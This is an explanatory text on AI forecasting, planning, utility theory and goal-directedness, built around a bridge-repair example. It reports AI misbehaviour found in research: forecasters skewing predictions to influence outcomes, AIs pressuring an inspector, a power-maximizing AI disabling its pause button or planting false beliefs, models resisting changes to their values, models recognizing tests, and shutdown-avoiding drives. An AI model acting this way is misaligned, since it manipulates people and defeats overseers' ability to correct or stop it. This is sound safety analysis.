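The spring 2026 Metaculus questions were about events that would be settled between January and May. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Turtel and colleagues used questions about events 7 to 90 days ahead. On ForecastBench, half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled.

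Most things stay as they are over a few weeks, so Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo. That is good advice for forecasting a quarterly delivery figure, but over thirty years new technologies and institutions can change which past cases are relevant. In some physical systems, chaos also limits how far ahead forecasts can be made.

AI systems will give long-range forecasts on request. In July 2026, Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040 (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). Within five minutes it answered 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. Their agreement is a good sign that none of them made a gross error, but all three could share a mistake because they drew on much the same public knowledge.

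Nobody can score these answers until 2040, and even then a single outcome will say little about a forecaster's accuracy. If the rate of colds doesn't halve, a forecast of 7% gets a log score of −0.07 and a forecast of 1% gets −0.01. Checking whether a system's 7% forecasts come true 7% of the time would require hundreds of such questions on unrelated subjects and a 14-year wait for the answers. By then the system would be long out of date. So the claim that an AI can foresee the course of a society over decades has not yet been tested directly, and success on quarterly questions is weak evidence for it.

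### What happens and what would happen

Tournaments also differ from planning in that forecasters estimate how likely an event is given everything people are already doing, while a planner has to estimate how likely it would be if the planner took some action. A planner that relies on past records can get this estimate badly wrong.

Suppose a county has finished 200 bridge repairs and hired an outside consultant for half of them, mostly the hard ones. The table shows how many finished on time.

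| | With a consultant | Without a consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Easy repairs | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Hard repairs | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All repairs | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Overall, repairs with a consultant finished on time less often. Yet the consultant raised the chance by ten percentage points for both easy and hard repairs. If the county hired one for every repair, about 65% would finish on time, the average of 90% and 40%. If it never hired one, about 55% would. (This assumes that nothing except difficulty affected both the hiring and the delays.) Researchers on causation write the difference as

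P(on time | consultant) = 0.50

P(on time | do(consultant)) = 0.65

where "do" means that somebody brings the action about, whatever would usually have led to it. A forecaster who hears only that the county has hired a consultant should say 50%, and will earn an excellent score for it. An AI that used the 50% and 70% figures to plan would turn the consultant down and cut its own chance of success from 65% to 55%.

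Tournament scores can't reveal this mistake, because nobody observes what would have happened if the planner had chosen the action it rejected. De Neufville similarly argues that a forecast giving only a probability is of little use to someone making a decision, who needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. The world-model theorem concerns the effects of actions, but only for an agent already competent in the environment. To estimate those effects in a new environment, researchers need randomized experiments, or simulations in which they can try every action.

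### Simulating particular people

Many of the actions in the bridge plan work through people, so the AI has to predict how this inspector would respond to these calculations. One approach is to have a language model play the person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a model, which then answered survey questions as that person. On a standard social survey, the model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, for example, the model gets 68% right.

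Later tests on a wider range of tasks were less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies on real people and on simulations built from detailed records of them. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and the simulation's was only about 0.2, which means the simulations accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones. Adding detail about each person helped to predict who would score higher than whom, but did little to improve predictions of the exact answers.

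Both projects mostly measured answers to questionnaires. An inspector deciding whether to accept a patch can look at the bridge and consult colleagues, and has a career at stake, none of which is in an interview transcript. A plan is therefore weak if it fails unless one named official reacts as predicted. A plan that needs any one of twenty contractors to accept a fair price can still work when the predictions about each of them are poor. Experiments on persuasion test more directly whether an AI can change what people do.

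### Forecasts that change what they predict

The scores so far assumed that a forecast has no effect on the event. Forecasts about people often do. Suppose a trusted AI publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run, and customers read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces 20%, most customers stay calm and the chance of a run is indeed 20%. If it announces 95%, they panic and the chance is 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, but they don't earn the same expected log score:

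announcing 20%: 0.20 × ln 0.20 + 0.80 × ln 0.80 ≈ −0.50

announcing 95%: 0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05 ≈ −0.20

The AI scores higher if there is a panic, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. An AI that maximized its score would help to ruin the bank, even if it said nothing false and had no hostility towards the bank.

Researchers call such forecasts performative. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast p a fixed point if announcing p makes the true probability equal to p. Its bank example has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The log score ranks 60% last and gives 10% and 90% the same score, so the forecaster has no reason under this score to prefer the calm outcome to the run.

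The best-scoring forecast need not even be accurate. Suppose the chance of a run is 24% plus 0.4 times whatever the AI announces. Only 40% comes true exactly, since 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.40, and it has an expected Brier score of 0.240. If the AI announces 20% instead, the chance of a run is 32% and the expected Brier score is

0.32 × 0.8² + 0.68 × 0.2² = 0.232

which is better. The AI does best by understating the danger by 12 percentage points, because the understatement calms people and makes the outcome more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it is a forecast of 0 or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no questions they can design a proper rule that brings the best forecast as close to a fixed point as anyone likes, provided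 that the forecast has only limited influence. With three or more outcomes no proper rule can do this.

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) made the problem well known among AI safety researchers. In it, people working on a general prediction machine come to suspect that rewarding it for accuracy also rewards self-fulfilling forecasts. The machine doesn't have to plan this. If a developer releases several versions of a forecaster and keeps whichever scores best, a version that tends to announce 95% will beat one that tends to announce 20%.

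One way to weaken a forecaster's incentive to influence outcomes is to train it to treat them as given, so that it gets no credit for changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to or near fixed points, which are forecasts that remain accurate after people react to them, though not necessarily to the fixed point people would choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, so that none gains an advantage by causing a panic that makes the outcome easier for all of them to predict.

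### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the research organization LawZero, wants to remove the incentive from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that forms causal theories about the world and uses them to answer questions, but has no lasting goals and can only compute probabilities. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turn the idea into a mathematical argument.

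Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from it. Bengio and colleagues would start by rewriting nearly all the training text as a record of who said what. "The bearings are sound" becomes "the contractor wrote on 3 May that the bearings are sound", which is true even if the contractor was lying. Whether the bearings are sound becomes a separate hidden variable, which the predictor has to estimate because it helps explain what people wrote. A user can then ask whether the bearings are sound, instead of asking what a contractor would say about them.

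Training pushes the predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give for a fixed set of data. Nothing that happens after a forecast is released may feed back into that training run, or into the choice of which version to keep. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. A predictor trained this way can still predict that announcing a 95% chance of a bank run would cause one, because it treats its own announcement as an action and calculates the effects, but training never rewards it for causing the run. If 20% and 95% would each be accurate once announced, separate code chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect.

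The same predictor also serves as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the chance of specified harms. If the increase is too large, the code withholds the answer.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, and the central theorem puts a limit on the chance of that:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe needs many steps, and a predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently, over many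 questions, to bring one about. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards consistently underestimating harm.

These are arguments, not measurements. The assumption about R is the easier one to doubt. Thousands of coordinated errors would be extremely unlikely if each arose independently, but a single feature inside a neural network can shift thousands of answers in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a pattern would either show up in the predictor's written explanations or make its predictions measurably worse. They concede that a network could contain beliefs that never appear in its explanations.

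A reader commenting on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on the forum LessWrong also doubted that the system in the 2025 proposal would lack awareness of its own situation, since a powerful enough predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself. The 2026 version in effect allows for this, since its predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers. Its safety therefore depends on how people train it, and no longer on what it doesn't know. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in practice, and that even a working Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents.

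Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that good prediction takes planned experiments also applies here. They count even choosing which thoughts to think, and in what order, as a kind of steering. Bengio's design moves these choices into code outside the network, where people can inspect them and the guardrail can block them. This is an improvement over leaving them hidden in a network, but the experiments still need an agent, and Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't extend to agents built on top of the predictor. Such an agent would be easy to build. A short program could query the predictor for the consequences of each of a thousand actions, score the results and carry out the action with the best score. The program would be goal-directed, with the honest predictor as its world model.

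In a 2026 interview, Robert Wiblin told Bengio that companies are building agents because customers want them. Bengio answered that a predictor without goals could soon improve the monitors companies already put around their agents, because blocking a harmful action only requires predicting that it would do harm. The next step in his programme is to design an agent on the same principles.

The monitor has to estimate what would happen if the agent took an action that perhaps nobody has ever tried. Matching professional forecasters on quarterly questions is weak evidence of how well it would do this. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee also excludes honest mistakes, so a predictor with no goals could still approve a disastrous action because its data contained nothing like it.

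## Ranking futures by preference

The short program that turns an honest predictor into an agent adds a score for each outcome, which the predictor lacks. These scores are different from probabilities, and both are different from the ranking of actions that the agent needs in the end, though the three are easy to confuse. Suppose the bridge AI has to book a crane for either Monday or Thursday, and three futures are possible.

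| Future | Value | Chance if the AI books Monday | Chance if the AI books Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew finishes the lift on Monday | 100 | 35% | 0% |
| The crew finishes the lift on Thursday | 70 | 25% | 90% |
| Wind stops the lift and the county loses its slot | 0 | 40% | 10% |

If the AI books Monday, the most likely future is the lost slot, which is also the worst. The future it prefers is a Monday finish. But the AI can only choose a booking, so it has to rank bookings:

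booking Monday: 0.35 × 100 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.40 × 0 = 52.5

booking Thursday: 0.90 × 70 + 0.10 × 0 = 63

It should book Thursday, even though that rules out its favourite future. An agent that maximised the chance of its favourite future would book Monday and lose the slot four times in ten.

The same probabilities can be combined with any set of values. An AI at a rival crane firm, which gets the job only if the first lift fails, would value the lost slot at 100 and the other futures at 0, so it would prefer that the county book Monday. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Here "intelligence" means skill at finding means to ends. If it also included wisdom about which ends are worth having, the thesis would be much less plausible.

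### The utility theorem

An agent's choices between gambles can determine the values in the table, by a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes. A gamble, or lottery, gives each outcome a probability, so each plan for the bridge is a lottery. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms.

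- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers patching to replacing and replacing to waiting, it prefers patching to waiting.
- Continuity: very small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse a preference. An agent that would give up any benefit to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a winter closure breaks this axiom.
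- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers. If it prefers patching to replacing, it still does when a coin toss might cancel either plan.

For any agent that satisfies all four, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, or is indifferent, exactly when

Σ L(outcome) × u(outcome) ≥ Σ M(outcome) × u(outcome)

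The first bridge example shows why. We can set a June opening at 100 and a winter closure at 0. By continuity, the agent values some gamble between the two exactly as much as a guaranteed September opening. If that gamble has a 40% chance of June, September is worth 40. By independence, the agent can substitute that gamble for September wherever September appears. Patching, with a 50% chance of June and 20% of September, is then as good as a gamble between June and winter with a 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.58 chance of June. For replacing, with a 30% chance of June and 65% of September, the figure is 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.56. The agent chooses patching because it gives the better chance of June, and the utilities are 58 and 56, as before.

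The scale of u is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each leaves the agent's choices unchanged. So the theorem can't be used to compare how much the county wants the bridge with how much the inspector wants a quiet summer. It also doesn't show that any real agent satisfies the axioms, or that an agent satisfying them is calculating anything. The axioms don't restrict what an agent wants, so even one that wants every bridge shut forever can satisfy all four.

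### Goals as target probabilities

Levine compares this picture with one from theoretical neuroscience called active inference, in which a goal is itself a probability distribution. The distribution g gives a high probability to whatever the agent would like to observe. Levine describes a creature whose goal gives almost all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold would surprise it, so it dresses warmly. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x). The agent scores each policy π as follows and picks one with a low score:

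F(π) = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

The first term is the expected surprise relative to the goal. In the second, I is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state zₜ from the observation xₜ.

Suppose the bridge AI's goal gives June 70%, September 25% and winter 5%. With natural logarithms, the expected surprise is 1.35 for patching and 1.16 for replacing the bearings, so the AI would replace them if it considered only the first term. Minimizing expected surprise is the same as maximizing expected utility, with log g as the utility. If that utility is rescaled so that June is 100 and winter is 0, September is 61. Levine points out that any bounded utility function over observations can be written this way.

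The information term can change the decision. If the AI is sure to find out which outcome happened, I equals the entropy of the outcome, which is 1.03 for patching and 0.79 for replacing. The scores become 0.32 for patching and 0.37 for replacing, so the AI patches. Each score now measures how far the AI's forecast is from the goal distribution, so the AI tries to make its forecast match 70%, 25% and 5%. It would even choose patching over a guaranteed June opening, which would score 0.36. A county would want the guaranteed opening, so a goal in this form should put nearly all its probability on the results people want, as the 37°C goal does.

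The term is meant to make the agent gather information without first working out how it will use it. Levine describes this as a substitute for full planning that takes less computation. An AI built this way might also keep questioning the inspector about things that make no difference to the bridge.

### What an agent can rank

The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. How outcomes are defined affects the people around an AI more than the choice between utilities and target probabilities does.

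In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states of the world from all other preferences. An AI that cares only whether the bridge is open on 1 July doesn't care whether the inspector read the calculations and approved them or gave in after getting forty emails a day. If the emails work slightly more often, it sends them. An AI that ranks whole trajectories can count the emails against the result. It can also prefer trajectories in which people could have switched it off at any time, which is hard to express as a fact about the bridge in July.

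Ranking trajectories doesn't make an AI safe, since it could prefer the trajectories with more emails. The distinction between ranking trajectories and ranking end states depends on how much detail a state includes. If the state in July includes the inspector's memories of June, even a ranking of end states can penalize the pestering.

In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo doubts that scoring whole futures is the best way to describe goals. Utility functions are "global but shallow", because they score every possible world, usually by simple features. A goal-model is "local but deep", a detailed picture of how the agent wants part of the world to be, like an architect's vision of a cathedral. The architect keeps working towards the vision without being able to quantify how much worse some other cathedral would be. A rocket fixed on a target also corrects its course without calculating how bad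 each possible miss would be. Ngo thinks goal-models work best when the agent is close to the goal. A school student who wants to run a large company is too far away to steer towards it, and first has to choose between plans by their chances of success.

An AI with a goal-model of the finished bridge would work on the next thing that didn't match the model, such as a missing signature. It might never consider an indirect plan like persuading the county to appoint a friendlier inspector. It might also reject every compromise that residents suggested, because it would have no way to rate a slightly different bridge as nearly as good. Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate", so these predictions are guesses.

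Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, would have an AI rank futures by what people are still able to do in them. In the version they simulated, a person's power in bits is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where V(g) is the person's chance of reaching goal g if they pursue it, and the sum covers every goal they might have. Someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, because squaring the chances rewards reliability. The AI never tries to find out what anyone actually wants.

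Each person adds −2^(−W) to the total, so taking away someone's last choice between two options, from 1 bit to 0, lowers the total by 0.5. No other single person who already has at least 1 bit can gain enough to make up for this, however much power the AI gives them. But the combined gains of several people can outweigh the loss. For example, raising two others from 1 bit to 3 adds 0.75.

In five training runs on a small grid, a simulated robot with this objective learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a person whose destination it didn't know. Heitzig and Potham's analysis suggests that such an AI would also tend to divide resources equally and ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. They also found that it might disable its own destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they used it, and even its pause button if it thought it was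 very helpful. It might give people false beliefs about one another when these helped them reach more goals. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to count this as undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's total power. That condition is not very reassuring, because people need a pause button most when the AI's model is wrong, and the AI would use the same model to decide whether to disable the button.

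### The argument from avoidable losses

Many writers expect capable systems to act like utility maximizers whatever their designers intended. Suppose an AI prefers a red crane to a blue one, a blue one to a yellow one and a yellow one to a red one, and will pay $10 to swap a crane for one it prefers. A supplier can sell it three swaps, collect $30 and leave it with the crane it started with. Levine suggests that competition may gradually eliminate agents like this. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* describes the general claim that an agent that departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, which means that some other strategy never does worse and in some situations is certain to do better.

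Shah objects to inferring goals from consistency, because any behaviour fits some utility function. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, an agent's utility function could rate its actual history above every other. A robot arm that twitches forever maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. Even the crane buyer may be getting what it wants, if it enjoys swapping cranes. The argument has force if the agent cares only about future states, such as its bank balance, but then someone has to show that a given AI has such preferences.

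Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah and argues that coherence still pushes agents towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. *There are no coherence theorems* goes further than Shah and disputes the claim that theorems show that non-maximizers follow dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't show this, since it assumes its axioms and doesn't mention losses.

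The case for completeness is especially weak. Suppose the AI has a contract for steel railings at $1,000. It has no preference between steel and timber, and a $100 discount on either wouldn't make it prefer that one. It might swap steel for timber at the same price, then swap back to steel at $1,100, and lose $100. But it can avoid this without filling the gaps in its preferences, by never accepting an offer that is worse than one it has already given up. The philosopher Adam Bales also examined the argument that advanced AI must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation, and concluded that the argument fails.

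So avoidable losses alone don't force a capable system to become a utility maximizer. A more direct reason to expect goal-directed AI is that developers train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks. Reinforcement learning gives an agent's actions a numerical score, but Levine warns that agents often don't adopt that score as their own goal, especially outside the training environment. Current models also still have inconsistencies that can be exploited. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes findings that these inconsistencies can cause losses, including through trades that extract value, and that interventions can reduce the inconsistencies. Developers therefore have a reason to train them away.

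### Do language models have utilities?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could describe language models' preferences. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed 23 models pairs of them. The models had to say which they preferred and could answer only A or B. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered A would count as indifferent. They then fitted a bell curve to each outcome's utility, with mean μ and variance σ², so that the chance of preferring x to y is

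P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities were better at predicting the choices of more capable models. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of random sets of three options formed a cycle like the crane buyer's, whereas 25% would if the answers were random. The larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average utility of its outcomes, which is the value the theorem requires. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

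Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models had stronger preferences against coercive power, but also against changes to their own values.

The models' utilities also became more similar as capability rose. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is due to overlapping training data. The finding is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but in practice goals have varied less than the thesis allows. A developer with very different data or training might still get very different goals.

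*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint for every pair of countries, so the ten-to-one figure shouldn't be read as a fixed fact about the model. The neutral answers don't prove that it has no such preferences, because Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it may deny them when asked outright. An AI that has to send one ambulance to one of two villages can't answer "neutral", so the forced choice is the more relevant test for that job.

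A choice on a questionnaire has no consequences for a model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. More capable models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a job when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. All 20 tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of the effect implies that a model choosing between such a question and an otherwise similar one would pick the former about one time in seven. This would be a bad trait in an AI that has to tell a county its bearings are cracked.

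More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation weakened to −0.60 when Wang and colleagues excluded models that often chose by position. For professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which was not significant. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from weak models choosing between A and B based on position.

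The retest that most weakens a strong reading of *Utility Engineering* is Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They fitted utilities to seven models in the same way, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. If the utilities worked like human desires, models should write better for outcomes they ranked highly. Blind AI judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, because when they were simply urged to try hard, the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time. Their work also got worse when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, which shows that they responded to what the sponsor would fund.

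However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persist for different lengths of time at a task that earns a donation, depending on who receives the money. Preferences may affect whether a model keeps working more than how well it writes. Either way, an AI's consistent ranking of outcomes on a questionnaire is weak evidence that it will work towards the outcomes it ranks highest.

An AI acting for a county also has to estimate how much the county values each outcome. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models make this kind of judgement consistently. For example, if a model says that someone would pay $500 for one bicycle and $300 for another, it should also say that they would be equally happy with the first bicycle or with the second plus $200. The paper concluded that no single utility function could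 faithfully summarize the models' answers. If two plans score 58 and 56, such inconsistencies could easily decide which one the AI picks.

### Telling real goals from apparent ones

One way to measure goal-directedness is by how much a proposed goal helps to predict behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that always goes towards cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or right. Random guessing would give each of the mouse's turns a probability of 50%. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese would raise this to nearly 100%, a gain of almost one bit per turn. If the mouse went towards the cheese only 75% of the time, the gain would be about 0.19 bits.

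The measure applies only to a goal that the observer has already proposed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the problem of telling one goal from a more finely specified one. The mouse may want any cheese, or only cheese within a metre, and it would make the same turns either way. Beliefs add to the problem because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and world model. If the bridge AI always books Thursday, it may expect wind on Monday or may not value finishing early. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues address this by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then working out which preferences would best explain the decision. Wang and colleagues describe the models in that study as only moderately coherent.

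Changing a system's situation gives better evidence of whether it has a goal than watching it does. Levine's example is a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and the room gets colder. It kept the room warm only while it was connected to a heater. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, proposes similar intervention tests to separate systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also argues that a goal requires a persistent state to track it. That state may be outside the network, since even a language model without goals of its own can pursue one that somebody writes into its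 input.

A judge can apply both ideas to the bridge AI. To find where it stores the goal, the judge can delete the task note from its input and see whether it still works towards reopening the bridge. To test whether the goal is stable, the judge can cancel the crane and see whether the AI looks for another route. To separate goals from beliefs, the judge can tell the AI that Monday will be calm, with a 90% chance of a Monday finish and a 10% chance of losing the slot. By the values in the table, booking Monday is then worth 90 and booking Thursday 63, so an AI with those values should switch to Monday. If it still books Thursday, it is acting from habit, doesn't believe the forecast or has other values.

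Each intervention rules out some goals, but others that differ more subtly can always remain. For example, an AI that wants the bridge open and one that wants to appear to want this during tests will pass the same tests, as long as they can tell when they are being tested. Wang and colleagues note that recent models often can, so the most informative interventions are those the AI has no reason to think are tests.

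## Searching for a plan

A world model predicts where a plan would lead and a ranking scores the result, but the AI still has to find plans worth evaluating. There are usually far more possible plans than any computer could check, so planners take shortcuts. These shortcuts affect which plans the AI finds and how much people should trust those plans.

### From a tree to an action

The most direct method is to search the tree of possible futures backwards. The AI starts at the ends of the branches, where it can score the outcomes. Where the next event is random, it averages the scores, weighted by probability. Where it has a choice, it keeps the highest score. Once it has worked back to the present, every available action has a score, and it takes the highest-scoring one.

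An agent that chooses among 10 options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all, even if each plan had only one possible outcome. The theoretical agent AIXI considers every plan, which is one reason nobody can run it.

One shortcut is to look only a few steps ahead and estimate how good the resulting situation is. With ten options at each step, looking five steps ahead gives 100,000 plans, but a bad estimate can lead the AI to choose a bad plan. Another shortcut is to drop unpromising options early. If a rule of thumb keeps two of the ten options at each step, about a million plans remain over twenty steps, but the AI will miss even an excellent plan if the rule drops its first move. MuZero uses both shortcuts, with a neural network that makes the estimates and suggests moves.

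Planning in layers reduces the number of checks even further. Suppose the bridge AI divides the 20 steps into four stages: diagnosis, permit, hiring and repair. It first picks one of 10 broad approaches to each stage, which gives 10,000 combinations. Then it plans the five steps inside each stage separately, which takes 4 × 100,000 checks. The total is 410,000 instead of 10²⁰. This reduction depends on the stages having little effect on one another. If the cheapest way to get the permit uses up the only fortnight when a crane is free, the repair plan fails and the AI has to reconsider the broad approach.

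Most planners also replan. They carry out the first step, look at what happened and search again from there. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that builds a new model of the future at every time step from everything it has observed so far. Holtman notes that computing the best policy exactly is usually intractable, so a real agent would use a reasonably good one. Replanning means the AI doesn't have to prepare for every possible cancellation in advance, but it can't recover money already spent on the wrong bearings.

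### What a survey is worth

Sometimes the best first step doesn't directly advance the goal. Suppose the bridge may have damage beyond the two cracked bearings, and the damage is equally likely to be minor or major. One of the AI's two plans is replacement, which does badly if the damage is minor because the county may refuse to pay for it.

| | Chance of success if damage is minor | Chance of success if damage is major | Average |
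|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: patch the bearings | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Plan B: replace them | 50% | 60% | 55% |

The plans are equally good, so an AI that compared only these two could toss a coin. But if it surveys the bridge first, it can patch when the damage is minor and replace when it is major:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

If the delay lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, surveying first still gives a 70% chance. The survey raises the chance of success by 15 points even though it repairs nothing.

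The survey can be worth the wait even if it is sometimes wrong. If it is right 80% of the time, the AI's chance of success is 67% before accounting for the delay and 62% after. If it is right less than 62.5% of the time, it isn't worth the wait.

Information is worth having only if the AI can act on it. If the county can afford only a patch, the survey leaves the chance of success at 55%, and the delay cuts it to 50%. Signing a contract for the patch before the survey would have the same effect. Money and freedom of action are therefore valuable here because they keep plan B available.

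The survey would also help an AI that wants the repair to fail. Suppose this AI has to choose one of the same two plans. Without the survey, its chance of getting what it wants is 45% with either plan. With the survey, it can replace when the damage is minor and patch when it is major, which raises its chance to 65%. Before counting the delay, the survey adds 20 percentage points to this AI's chance, the same as for the AI that wants the bridge open.

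### From surveys to self-protection

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) applies this kind of reasoning to the AI itself. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version, gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. If somebody turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so preventing that serves its goal. More computing power and better algorithms would help it play better. If somebody changed its goal, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to protect the goal. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless designers explicitly counteract them.

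Omohundro allows some exceptions. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) mentions an AI whose goal is to turn itself off. An agent might also gain from changing its own goals, for example by adopting a visible desire for revenge to deter rivals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper, goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

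The argument shows that resources would help with many goals, but it leaves out the effort and risk of getting them. If the bridge AI's budget already covers the survey and both plans, another million dollars wouldn't raise its 70% chance of success, and stealing the money would endanger the project. An AI could always use more money if it were told to reopen as many bridges as possible, or if it kept trying to raise a 99% chance of success to 99.9%.

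### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced such examples with a count of how many goals favour an action. They define the power of an agent in state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

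In the main example, a robot can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down, and can never go back. There are four states where it can stay for good: one in the left room, two in the right room, and shutdown. If the robot cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, only where it ends up matters.

Any set of rewards can be shuffled among the states in every possible way. Across these shufflings, each of the four resting places gets the highest of their four rewards equally often, so shutdown is the robot's only best option in at most a quarter of them. Turner and colleagues proved that at least half of the shufflings favour avoiding shutdown, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to three-quarters. With many more places to end up, as in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one goal in a million would favour dying immediately.

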